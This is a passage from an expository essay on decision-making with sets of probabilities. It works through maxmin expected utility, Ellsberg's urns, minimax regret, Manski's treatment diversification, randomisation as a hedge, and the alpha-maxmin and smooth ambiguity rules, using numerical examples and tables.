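2. For each option f there is a sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good. Call it I(f). Certainty-independence implies that halving all the payoffs of f halves I(f), and that adding c to every payoff adds c to I(f).
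3. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(f + g) ≥ I(f) + I(g). If f and g differ in value, add a constant to the worse one until they are equally good, apply the axiom to the half-and-half mixture, and subtract the constant again.
4. Take any option f and let v = I(f). By step 2, every mixture of f with the sure amount v is also worth v, and by step 3 the options worth more than v form a convex region. A flat boundary therefore passes through both f and v with all the better options on one side of it. The tilt of the boundary gives a belief p_f for which E(f) is exactly v, while E(g) is at least I(g) for every other option g.
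5. Collect these beliefs for all options and add their averages and limits. No belief in the resulting set values f below I(f), and p_f values it at exactly I(f). So I(f) is the minimum.

Conversely, any agent that follows the maxmin rule with a closed convex set of beliefs satisfies the first five axioms. If non-degeneracy also holds, the set is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit. If full independence held, step 3 would be an equality and the set would contain only one belief.

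For the event E with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, the formula is simple. An option that pays x if E happens and y otherwise is worth

V = 0.25 × (the larger of x and y) + 0.75 × (the smaller).

The lower payoff gets three quarters of the weight, whichever state it occurs in. No single probability can do this, because a single probability gives each state a fixed weight.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's setup needs lotteries with known odds as outcomes. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) derived the same rule without such lotteries, using Savage's kind of options, which have ordinary outcomes. In Schmeidler's earlier theory, an agent's probabilities need not add up to 1. In the example, E and its opposite would get 0.25 each. If v(A) is the number this theory gives event A, the two theories agree when v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B, and the agent's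 set consists of every distribution that gives each event A a probability of at least v(A). In general they differ, partly because different sets can give every event the same lowest probability.

### Ellsberg's urns and the four options

An agent who compares lower expectations makes both popular choices at the three-colour urn, as at Levi's second step. The agent prefers red to black whenever the lowest probability of black is below 1/3, and prefers black or yellow to red or yellow whenever the lowest probability of yellow is below 1/3. A set in which the probability of black ranges only from 0.32 to 0.35 meets both conditions, so the set need not contain every composition of the urn.

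Gilboa and Schmeidler start from Ellsberg's other experiment, which uses two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the chooser isn't told the proportions in the second. People typically don't care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. If the chooser's probability of red in the second urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the maxmin rule values a bet on either colour there at 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the first urn. Bewley's own theory leaves these choices open, but he considers the maxmin rule's agreement with them an advantage.

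In the four-option example, the bets on and against E are worth 0.25 each, the sure amount 0.4 and the coin mixture 0.5. Without a coin the agent takes the sure 0.4, and with one it takes the mixture. It also prefers the coin to be fair, because a device that selected the bet on E 60% of the time would be worth only 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.45.

Without the coin, then, the maxmin agent takes an option that E-admissibility forbids. With the coin, this conflict disappears, and von Neumann's minimax theorem explains why. If the agent can choose any mixture of finitely many options and its set is closed and convex, then

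max over f of min over p of E_p(f) = min over p of max over f of E_p(f).

The right-hand side finds the belief under which the best option is worth least. Statisticians call this belief the least favourable prior. Here it is p = 0.5, where the best option is worth 0.5. The maxmin choice is always a best response to such a belief. This does not make the belief credible, because the calculation selects it for being bad for the agent, regardless of how well the evidence supports it compared with other beliefs in the set.

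The mixture's value of 0.5 depends on when the agent evaluates it. The axioms treat a mixture as a lottery within each state, as if someone tossed the coin after E was settled. If the agent tosses the coin first and then re-evaluates, it holds a plain bet worth 0.25 and may wish it had taken the 0.4.

### Filling the gaps in unanimity with caution

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) show in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that one agent can use both the maxmin rule and Bewley's unanimity rule, though the two look like rival ways of using a set of beliefs. They give the agent two preference relations, one objective and one subjective. A choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. The objective relation may be incomplete, but the subjective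 one has to be complete because the agent must eventually choose.

They compare an objectively rational preference to a proof, which starts from accepted facts and may use decision-theoretic axioms as steps. Full independence is a suitable step because, if there is a proof that f is at least as good as g, the usual argument for independence extends it to their mixtures with h. Independence is less compelling for subjective preferences. Suppose the agent knows nothing about an event E and so judges the bets on and against E equally good. Mixing the bet against E half and half with the bet on E removes all the ambiguity, while mixing the bet on E with itself changes nothing. The agent can reasonably prefer the first mixture, so subjective preferences need to satisfy only certainty-independence.

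Two conditions join the relations:

- **Consistency.** If f is objectively at least as good as g, then it is subjectively at least as good too.
- **Caution.** If an uncertain option g is not objectively at least as good as a sure option f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

Given the other axioms for each relation, these conditions hold exactly when a single set of beliefs and a single utility function represent both relations, the objective one by unanimity and the subjective one by maxmin. For example, a bet on E is worth more than a sure 0.2 under every belief, so by consistency the agent ranks it above 0.2. It is worth less than a sure 0.3 under some beliefs, so by caution the agent ranks 0.3 at least as high as the bet. The same reasoning applies to every amount below or above 0.25, so the agent must value the bet at 0.25. Uncertainty aversion follows from the other axioms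 and need not be assumed. If caution is strengthened so that the agent strictly prefers the sure option, the subjective relation need only be complete, transitive and continuous.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) illustrates the combined rule with a panel of experts. If all the epidemiologists advising a prime minister think one policy has the higher expected utility, the government adopts it. If they disagree, the government applies the precautionary principle and judges each policy by the opinion of the expert who is most pessimistic about it. The paper also shows that the combined rule may lead to plans the agent later wants to abandon, unless the agent enlarges the set of beliefs.

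Caution has the advantage over inertia that the agent's history doesn't matter. When the beliefs in the set disagree about whether a bet is better than a sure amount, caution selects the sure amount, whereas Bewley's theory selects the status quo. A cautious agent with a sure 0.4 therefore keeps it when offered the bet on E, and one with the bet trades it for the sure 0.4. Bewley's agent would keep whichever it had.

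However, the theorem justifies the maxmin rule only to the extent that caution is justified, and Gilboa and colleagues call caution much more demanding than consistency. Without caution, the agent could choose by the maxmin rule on any closed convex subset of the original set. If its choices also satisfied full independence, that subset would contain just one belief, so the agent would again be relying on a single probability. Because consistency alone doesn't settle the matter, an agent with incomplete objective preferences has to decide whether it cares more about independence or caution.

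The theorem also does not show that unanimity is the right starting point. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who prefer f to g only if the lowest value of f exceeds the highest value of g. This is the comparison behind interval dominance, and it leaves many more pairs unranked than unanimity does. It can still lead to the same maxmin preference, because caution only uses comparisons with a sure amount. A sure amount has the same value under every belief, so interval dominance and unanimity agree on those comparisons.

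### Insurance and side bets

Bewley rejected the maxmin rule for economics because of its predictions about insurance. Of the two people with utility log(1 + x) discussed earlier, one will have 1 unit in the bad state and 3 in the good state, and the other will have the reverse. The first wants to buy cover that pays in the bad state, and the second can sell it. The prices below are for a small amount of cover, in units in the good state per unit received in the bad state.

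| Rule | Probability of the bad state | Most the first will pay | Least the second will accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 1/4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Unanimity with inertia | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Maxmin | 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

Under unanimity, ambiguity prevents the trade. Under maxmin, it makes both people keener to trade than they would be with a single probability of 1/4, because their worst beliefs differ. The first person is poorer in the bad state, so her worst belief gives that state a probability of 0.5. The second is poorer in the good state, so his worst belief gives the bad state a probability of only 0.1. Cover helps each of them in the state where they are poorer.

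They will trade until each has 2 units in both states, then stop. Someone whose income is the same in every state has the same gap between buying and selling prices under either rule. The maxmin rule can therefore explain why people with secure incomes don't bet on things they disagree about, but not why people who face a real risk don't insure against it. Bewley also shows in a diagram that two maxmin agents who choose different uncertain positions from the same set of options would want to make side bets with each other afterwards, a prediction that his own theory avoids.

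The two theories also differ about prices. Suppose a buyer will lose 1 if E happens, a seller has nothing at stake, utility is proportional to money and both consider probabilities of E from 0.25 to 0.75. Under the maxmin rule, the buyer would pay up to 0.75 for full cover and the seller would accept 0.75, so there is no gap between their prices. Under unanimity with inertia, the buyer would pay at most 0.25, while the seller would still require at least 0.75. Bewley cites experiments by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that tend to confirm a gap even when the loss falls on the buyer, but he notes that such gaps have many other explanations.

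This counts against the maxmin rule more as a description of insurance markets than as advice, because buying cover when the chance of a loss is unclear seems sensible. Bewley thinks the rule is a better foundation for statistics than his own, since a statistician needs a sound rule for reaching a decision and gains nothing from incomplete preferences.

### One belief decides

Critics object that the maxmin agent ignores every belief in the set except the worst. It prefers a sure 0.26 to the bet on E, although the bet is better at every probability above 0.26, which is 98% of the agent's range. Bewley's agent would also keep a sure 0.26 if it already had it, but only the maxmin agent would give up the bet to get it.

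The worst belief depends on the option. The agent uses a probability of 0.25 for E when it evaluates the bet on E and 0.75 when it evaluates the bet against E, so it has no fixed pessimistic opinion about E. This answers the complaint that the agent mistakes caution for evidence, but a single belief still determines the value of each option.

A better reply, from Gilboa and colleagues, is that the set in the 1989 theorem comes from the agent's preferences and need not contain every probability that the evidence allows. Someone whose evidence allows anything from 0.25 to 0.75 may choose as if the range were 0.4 to 0.6, and would then take the bet on E over a sure 0.26. But the set then reflects both what the agent knows and how much it dislikes ambiguity, and an observer can't separate the two. The reply also gives no guidance on how far to shrink the set. Other rules address this by giving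 some weight to the more favorable beliefs.

If the set does represent hard evidence, the objection seems right for ordinary choices. A guarantee of 0.26 is a poor reason to reject a bet that may well be worth 0.5 or more. The objection is weaker where falling below some level would be disastrous, though the utilities should already reflect part of that concern.

### Ties with dominated options

A free ticket that pays 1 if the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is black has an expected value of 0 under the belief that the urn contains no black balls. Its lower expectation is therefore 0, the same as having no ticket. The maxmin agent is indifferent between the two, even though the ticket might win. The rule can thus rank a weakly dominated option equal to the option that dominates it.

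Teddy Seidenfeld gives a more troubling example, in which an agent knows that a coin is biased towards heads but has no idea how strongly. Its set of beliefs contains every probability of heads above 0.5, but not 0.5 itself. Under every belief in the set, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth more than a sure 0.5, so unanimity favours the bet. But the bet has no smallest expected value, so the rule uses the lower limit, 0.5, and ranks the two options as equal.

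This second kind of tie cannot arise if the set is closed. As Schervish and colleagues point out, the maxmin rule then excludes any option that some alternative beats under every belief, as maximality and E-admissibility do. If g is better than f under every belief in the set, then g is worth more than f even under the belief that is worst for g. Under that belief, f is worth at least as much as under its own worst belief, so g has a higher minimum value than f. If every belief also gives every state a positive probability, the free ticket has a positive minimum value.

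But closing the set for Seidenfeld's coin means adding the belief that the coin is fair, which the agent knows to be false. A tie-breaking rule is more natural. When two options have equal lower expectations, the agent rejects one if it is worse than the other under some belief and better under none. The agent then takes the free ticket and the bet on heads. But its preferences are no longer continuous, because it prefers the bet to a sure 0.5 but would not if the bet's prize were even slightly smaller.

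That seems a small loss. But the tie-breaker handles only exact ties, so the agent would still take a sure 0.501 over the bet on heads. Dominance doesn't rule out that choice, because the sure amount is better if the bias is tiny, but the earlier objection that one end of the range decides everything still applies.

### Where the set ends

Since the worst belief usually lies on the edge of the set, small decisions about where to put the edge can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose a coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses and a statistician uses a confidence interval as the set of plausible probabilities of heads. The interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60 at the 95% level and from about 0.37 to 0.63 at the 99% level. An agent choosing between a sure 0.38 and a bet that pays 1 on heads takes the bet at the 95% level and the sure amount at the 99% level, although the tosses give no reason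 to prefer either level.

Rare disasters make the problem worse. Consider a project with a utility of 1 if all goes well and −1,000 if there is an accident, and a safe alternative worth 0.4. If the probability of an accident is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, the project's lower expectation is about 0.5 and the agent chooses it. Raising the upper limit to 1 in 1,000 reduces that expectation to just below 0, and the agent rejects the project. An agent that averaged evenly over the range would value the project at about 0.70 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, and would choose it in both. E-admissibility also depends on the upper limit, but less sharply. It requires the project with the narrower range and permits either option with the wider one.

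Gilboa and colleagues compare judging what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in a statistical test, and accept that the judgement is ultimately subjective. A defender of the maxmin rule can add that someone whose settled preferences satisfy the axioms never has to specify her set of beliefs, because her choices would reveal it. But someone who turns to the rule for advice has to specify the set before she can find out what to prefer. She can repeat the calculation with several plausible limits on the probability of the accident, as in a sensitivity analysis, and trust the answer if it stays the same. If it changes, the rule has only replaced her uncertainty about the probability with uncertainty about its limit.

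## Limiting regret and hedging between beliefs

An agent that follows the maxmin rule will trade the bet on E for a sure 0.26. Keeping the bet could lower its expected utility by at most 0.01, while trading it could lower its expected utility by as much as 0.49. An agent that limits regret compares these two losses and keeps the bet.

The regret of an option f against a belief p is the gap between f and the best response to p:

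R_p(f) = max E_p(g) over all available options g − E_p(f)

Under the minimax regret rule, the agent chooses the option whose largest regret across the set of beliefs is smallest. Regret in this sense is a shortfall in expected utility, and the agent need not feel anything. In the four-option example, where the probability p of E is between 0.25 and 0.75, the regrets are:

| Option | Regret at p = 0.25 | Regret at p = 0.5 | Regret at p = 0.75 | Largest regret |
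| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on E | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bet against E | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sure 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Coin mixture | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent chooses the coin mixture, or the sure 0.4 if it has no coin, as it would under the maxmin rule. The sure 0.4 is not a best response to any belief. But if the agent can randomise freely among finitely many options and its set of beliefs is closed and convex, its choice is always a best response to some belief in the set, an average of those under which its regret is largest. For the coin mixture, these beliefs are 0.25 and 0.75, and their average is 0.5.

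The rule avoids some of the maxmin rule's awkward ties. An agent offered a free ticket on black from Ellsberg's urn has no regret from taking it but a regret of up to 2/3 from refusing it.

The rule is also somewhat less sensitive than maxmin to where the set of beliefs ends. When the upper limit on the probability of an accident is 1 in 1,000, a maxmin agent rejects the project that could end in disaster and takes the safe option worth 0.4. At that limit, the project's largest regret is about 0.40 and the safe option's is about 0.50, so an agent limiting regret still chooses the project. But it would switch to the safe option if the limit rose slightly, to about 1 in 910.

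### Regret by belief and regret by state

Jürg Niehans and Savage proposed the original version of the rule, which did not use probabilities. It compared an option's payoff in each state with the best payoff available in that state. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) extended Savage's rule to agents with several beliefs. Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* describes an extension that averages an option's regrets across states under each belief and then takes the largest average.

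For any one belief, this average exceeds R_p(f) by

E_p(max g(s) over all available g) − max E_p(g) over all available g,

which is how much the agent would gain, on average, by learning the state before choosing. This amount is the same for every option. With a single belief, both methods therefore rank options by expected utility. With several beliefs they can disagree, because learning the state may be worth more under some beliefs than under others.

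Suppose the probability of E is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent can take either bet or a sure 0.45.

| Option | Largest regret, belief by belief | Largest average regret, state by state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on E | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Bet against E | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Sure 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

An agent bets against E if it measures regret belief by belief, but takes the sure amount if it measures regret state by state. The choices differ because state-by-state regret also includes the value of learning the state. That value is 0.4 when p is 0.6, where the bet against E does worst, but only 0.3 when p is 0.3, where the sure amount does worst.

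Measuring regret by belief seems to fit the problem of plausible probabilities better. If a coin is known to be fair, someone who bets on heads and loses has made no mistake that better information about the probabilities could have prevented. Both methods reduce to Savage's rule when the agent treats every distribution over the states as plausible, because the largest regret then always occurs under a belief that is certain of one state.

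### Choices that depend on the menu

Suppose the agent can choose only between the bet on E and the sure 0.4. The largest regret is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 for the bet and 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 for the sure amount, so the agent takes the bet. Adding the bet against E raises the largest regret of the bet on E to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, because the bet against E is worth 0.75 when p is 0.25. The sure amount's largest regret is still 0.35, so the agent switches to it. The new bet changes the agent's choice between the other two options even though the agent doesn't take the new bet.

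In Halpern and Leung's example, a delivery robot has fallen downstairs with a load of cupcakes and doesn't know whether it has broken one or ten. It can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or give up some utility to check the damage first. The last row shows an option they add later.

| Option | Payoff, one broken | Payoff, ten broken | Largest regret without the extra option | Largest regret with it |
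| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| Extra option | 20,000 | −20,000 | – | 20,000 |

Without the extra option, the robot checks. Adding it makes the robot continue without checking, even though the extra option, which doubles the stakes of continuing, has one of the largest regrets.

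The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because he thought an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), Manski replies that Chernoff relied on introspection and never argued that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes. Manski asks what would help a decision maker with the choice she actually faces. A farmer deciding whether to plant corn, plant soy or leave a field fallow wants to profit from that field. She has no reason to care whether her decision is consistent with what she would have chosen from a different set of crops. Manski thinks the only principle everyone should accept is to avoid dominated options, and he considers minimax regret one of several reasonable ways to choose among the rest.

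This is a good answer when the facts determine which options are available, but a weaker one when the agent or somebody else decides which options to consider. An adviser who wants the agent to take the sure 0.4 could get it to do so by pointing out that it can also bet against E. And an agent that overlooks an option it would never have chosen may still choose differently.

Choices from separate pairs can also go round in a circle. Suppose a ball may be red, black or yellow, every distribution is plausible, and the agent has three options:

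| Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When offered A and B, the agent takes A, because A could be better by 2 and B by only 1. By the same reasoning, it takes B over C and C over A. If all three are available, each has a maximum regret of 2, so the agent is indifferent between them. Manski accepts such cycles because he sees a clear case for transitivity only when dominance orders the options. Whether an agent can lose money by choosing this way depends on the sequence of offers.

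### The axioms of minimax regret

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, defines an agent as perceiving ambiguity when its choices depend on the menu in a way that violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition Chernoff defended. An agent with one belief never violates this condition, because minimising regret under a single belief is the same as maximising expected utility. An observer can therefore infer something from violations about how the agent sees its situation. Chernoff could accept this interpretation and still think the behaviour unreasonable.

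Halpern and Leung, building on Stoye's work, list axioms for a family of rules that measure regret state by state. The agent has a separate ranking of options for each menu. Each ranking is complete and transitive, and the agent never dislikes hedging between two equally good options. Three other axioms control how the menu matters:

- The ranking of two sure options is the same on every menu.
- Adding options that are never strictly the best in any state does not change how the agent ranks the others.
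- Mixing every option on the menu with the same option h, in the same proportions, does not change the ranking.

The last of these is a form of independence, and it holds because such mixing multiplies all regrets by the same number. Maxmin agents satisfy independence only when h is a sure option, but their rankings do not depend on the menu. Someone choosing between the two rules must therefore give up either full independence or independence from the menu.

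An agent that minimizes its maximum regret can satisfy independence and still want to hedge. When the menu contains only the bet on E and the bet against E, each has a regret of 0.5, so they tie. Mixing each bet half and half with the bet on E gives a menu of the bet on E and the coin mixture. Each of these has a regret of 0.25, so they also tie, as independence requires. But if the bet against E is added to this menu, the regret of the bet on E rises to 0.5 and the agent prefers the mixture. An agent following the maxmin rule prefers the mixture to the bet on E whether or not the bet against E is available.

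The agent also chooses differently at Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where it cannot make both popular choices if the bets come in separate pairs. In every state, the difference in payoff between bets I and II equals the difference between bets III and IV. With only two options on the menu, regret depends only on this difference, so an agent that prefers I to II must also prefer III to IV.

Suppose an agent minimises its maximum regret when choosing between two urns. The first is half red, and the second has a proportion of red between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent can bet only on red, each urn has a maximum regret of 0.1, so the agent is indifferent. If it can bet on either colour, a bet on the second urn has a maximum regret of 0.2, because the colour it did not choose might have a probability of 0.6. A bet on the first urn still has a maximum regret of 0.1, so the agent now prefers the first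 urn. Minimax regret therefore predicts that ordinary ambiguity aversion depends on whether the agent can choose the colour, whereas the maxmin rule does not.

### Dividing a population between treatments

Minimax regret has been influential in work on public policy, where a planner often has to choose treatments for many people before anyone knows which treatment is better. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease called x-pox that kills everyone who goes untreated. Exactly one of two treatments works, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save either everybody or nobody. If it gives one treatment to half the population and the other treatment to the rest, exactly half will survive.

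Let δ be the share of people who receive treatment A. The agency's regret, as a share of the population, is 1 − δ if A works and δ if B works. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when δ is one half. The maxmin rule gives the same answer here, since an even split also has the highest guaranteed survival rate.

The two rules disagree in less symmetrical cases. Suppose 900 people have an illness, the usual treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures somewhere between 40% and 70%. The planner wants to cure as many people as possible.

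| Allocation | Cures if the new treatment cures 40% | Cures if it cures 70% | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gets the usual treatment | 450 | 450 | 180 |
| Everyone gets the new treatment | 360 | 630 | 90 |
| 600 get the new one, 300 the usual one | 390 | 570 | 60 |

Under the maxmin rule, the planner gives everyone the usual treatment, which guarantees 450 cures. A planner who spreads probability evenly over the range expects the new treatment to cure 55% and gives it to everyone. A planner who limits regret divides the population. If the usual treatment cures a share a of patients and the new one cures between L and U, with a somewhere in between, the share who should get the new treatment is

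δ = (U − a)/(U − L),

which is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.4) = 2/3 here. At that point, the regret from having used the new treatment too much equals the regret from having used it too little.

This calculation does not depend on the sample being small. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) cites results by Manski in which the planner divides the population even when the range of possible effects is known exactly, because the data cannot narrow that range. When enough data would reveal the better treatment, according to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), a planner who minimises the largest mean regret gives everyone the same treatment, while one who minimises the largest mean squared regret divides the population. (The mean is over the samples the planner might have drawn.) Squaring gives more weight to large mistakes, so chance errors in the data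 can then also be a reason to divide the population.

*The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture* (Manski, 2009) shows that dividing the population also minimises the largest regret in a large class of problems where welfare is not proportional to the number of successes.

One objection is that similar people ought to receive similar treatment. In the x-pox case, an even split makes it certain that half the population will die from receiving the wrong treatment, while a uniform policy exposes everyone to the same risk. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy, and *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski 2025) considers the possibility that society prefers equal treatment. Minimax regret cannot settle which policy is better on this point, because the calculation includes only the number of cures.

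The case for dividing people is stronger when they don't all need treatment at once. If x-pox arrives in two equally large waves, the agency can split the first wave, see which treatment works and give it to everyone in the second. Three quarters of the population then survive, and the people in the second wave all receive the same treatment. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. (Another branch of research measures the regret that builds up over many repeated trials.)

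Investors diversify for similar reasons, though they need not be minimising regret. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, who found that dividing money evenly is roughly the best policy under the maxmin rule when all the investments are highly and similarly ambiguous. The summary applies this to charitable donations and treats doing nothing as one more option, which would receive only an equal share. This gives Mogensen's donor more guidance than inertia does, but only if the options are similarly ambiguous.

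### Hedging with a coin

A single patient with x-pox cannot take half of each treatment, so she can hedge only by choosing at random. A fair coin gives her a one-half chance of survival whichever treatment works. An agent that can choose between the bet on E and the sure 0.4 can reduce its largest regret from 0.15 to 0.105 by using a device that selects the bet with probability 0.7. The formula for δ gives the same figure, (0.75 − 0.4)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.7. But the agent still ends up with either the bet or the sure amount, whereas under the planner's division some people receive each treatment.

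The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin in a 1961 reply to Ellsberg. Tossing a fair coin to pick the colour, as Ellsberg thought people might do, gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Raiffa also combined the four bets on the three-colour urn into two plans:

- Plan 1: take bet I if the coin lands heads and bet IV if it lands tails.
- Plan 2: take bet II if the coin lands heads and bet III if it lands tails.

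Someone who makes the popular choices prefers the bet in plan 1 however the coin lands, so it seems she should prefer plan 1. But both plans give a one-half chance of $100 whatever the ball's colour. If the ball is red, for instance, plan 1 wins on heads and plan 2 wins on tails. Raiffa concluded that the popular choices are inconsistent.

A maxmin agent can resist this conclusion, but how it does so depends on whether it evaluates the coin or the ball first. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the probability of black is anywhere between 0 and 2/3.

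- **Ball first, then coin.** For each colour, the agent works out the chance of winning with the coin, and then applies its worst belief. Both plans are worth 1/2. The agent accepts that they are equivalent and denies that preferring each part of a plan means preferring the whole, because the coin hedges the ambiguous bets in plan 2.
- **Coin first, then ball.** The agent values each bet at its own lower expectation and averages the results. Plan 1 is worth ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1/2, and plan 2 is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/6. The agent prefers plan 1 and denies that the two are equivalent.

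Similarly, using a coin flip to choose between betting on E and betting against it is worth 0.5 if the agent evaluates E first, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms assume, but 0.25 if it evaluates the coin first.

The economist Kota Saito, in work published in 2015, allows for agents that are unsure whether randomising helps. In his theory, the agent puts a weight w on the value of a mixture with the state first and 1 − w on its value with the coin first. The coin mixture is then worth

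0.5w + 0.25(1 − w),

which is more than 0.4 if w is above 0.6. An observer can learn about w by asking what the agent would pay to have both bets available. If w is 0, having both is worth 0.25, the same as having just one. If w is 1, it is worth 0.5, because the agent thinks that it can hedge by choosing between them at random. Whether people actually value a coin in this way is a question for experiments.

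Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang (2020) connect the value of randomising to how the unknown probability comes about. Their agent has a collection of sets of beliefs and evaluates a mixture as if an unfriendly opponent picks a set before the coin lands, then picks the worst belief in that set after seeing which option the coin selected. If each set contains a single belief, the opponent can't react to the coin, and the mixture is worth 0.5. If there is only one set, containing all the beliefs, the opponent can react freely and the mixture is worth 0.25. Now suppose there are two sets, one with probabilities of E from 0.25 to 0.5 and the other from 0.5 to 0.75. In the first set, the worst case is 0.25 for the bet on E and 0.5 for the bet against E, so the mixture is worth 0.375. The second set gives the same figure with the bets reversed. The coin gives this agent some protection, but the agent would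 still take the sure 0.4.

### When a mixture protects

This timing is partly a matter of fact. If someone filled an urn yesterday, its contents cannot depend on a coin that the agent tosses today, so it is reasonable to treat the coin as a hedge. The hedge is useless if the person offering the bet sees the coin land and can still change the contents, or if the coin's result is linked to E in some unknown way.

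Even with a sealed urn, the agent needs to stick to the result. A maxmin agent that re-evaluates after the toss will exchange whichever bet the coin selects for the sure 0.4 if it still can. If it foresees this, the toss is worth only 0.4 to it from the start. To get the full 0.5, the agent has to commit in advance or keep judging the bet as part of the plan that produced it. An agent limiting regret has the same problem. Once its 70% device has selected the sure 0.4, that option's largest regret is 0.35, so the agent would rather have the bet.

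For mixing to help, the options also have to do well under different beliefs. Mixing a bet on E that pays 1 with one that pays 0.8 leaves the agent exposed to the same low probability of E. Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer prove in *Decision Theory Meets Linear Optimization Beyond Computation* that, under the maxmin rule, if only one option is best under some least favourable prior, the agent should choose that option outright. If the options are a bet on E, a bet against E and a sure 0.6, one least favourable prior is p = 0.5. The sure amount is better than either bet there, so the agent should take it without randomising. If the sure amount is 0.4 instead, p = 0.5 is the only least favourable prior, and the two bets tie for best under it, so randomising between them can help.

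The condition doesn't apply to limiting regret. When the only options are the bet on E and the sure 0.4, a maxmin agent gains nothing by randomising between them, because the sure amount is the only best option when p is 0.25. An agent limiting regret still gains from its 70% device, because the device reduces its regret from missing the bet if E turns out to be probable.

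## Rules that weigh the beliefs or distrust the set

Suppose the agent in the four-option example has no coin, so it must choose between the two bets and a sure 0.4. If it averages its beliefs evenly, each bet is worth 0.5, so it bets. If it uses the worst belief for each option, each bet is worth 0.25, so it takes the sure amount. Some rules value each bet between 0.25 and 0.5. Others can value it below 0.25, because the agent doubts that its set of beliefs contains the truth.

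### Weighing the worst case against the best

The alpha-maxmin rule, associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of an option's lower and upper expectations:

V(f) = α × (lower expectation) + (1 − α) × (upper expectation)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism, and α = 1 gives the plain maxmin rule. Each bet in the example is worth 0.25α + 0.75(1 − α) = 0.75 − 0.5α, so the agent takes the sure 0.4 when α is above 0.7 and bets when it is below. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn problem, if the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the agent makes both popular choices whenever α is above one half.

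This partly answers the objection that a maxmin agent would give up the bet on E for a sure 0.26. With α = 0.9 the bet is worth 0.3, so the agent keeps it. But the rule still ignores every belief between the two extremes, and a small change to the edge of the set can still change the agent's choice. With α = 0.7, the project that could end in disaster is worth about 0.62 if the upper limit on the probability of an accident is 1 in 2,000 and about 0.27 if it is 1 in 1,000. At the higher limit the agent switches to the safe option worth 0.4, as the maxmin agent did.

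It is also hard to tell α apart from the set. Consider three agents:

- one uses α = 0.7 and probabilities of E from 0.25 to 0.75;
- one uses α = 1 and probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6;
- one uses α = 0.6 and every probability from 0 to 1.

All three give the lower payoff a weight of 0.6 for any option that depends only on E, so they make the same choices among such options. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, mentions this lack of uniqueness as a further complication for a rule that already mixes beliefs with attitudes to uncertainty.

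### Averaging with a penalty for disagreement

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that uses all the beliefs, known as the smooth ambiguity model. The agent gives each belief p a weight μ(p), with the weights adding up to 1, and values an option by

V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p(f))

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as expected utility rises, a fall in expected utility under one belief counts for more than an equal rise under another. The agent then prefers options whose value varies little across its beliefs.

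Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 and uses the exponential form φ(x) = −e^(−θx), where a higher θ means more aversion to ambiguity. Either bet is then exactly as good as a sure amount of

−(1/θ) × log(½e^(−0.25θ) + ½e^(−0.75θ)).

| θ | Sure amount as good as either bet | Choice without a coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | Either bet |
| 2 | 0.44 | Either bet |
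| 3.6 | 0.40 | Almost exactly a tie |
| 10 | 0.32 | Sure 0.4 |
| Very large | 0.25 | Sure 0.4 |

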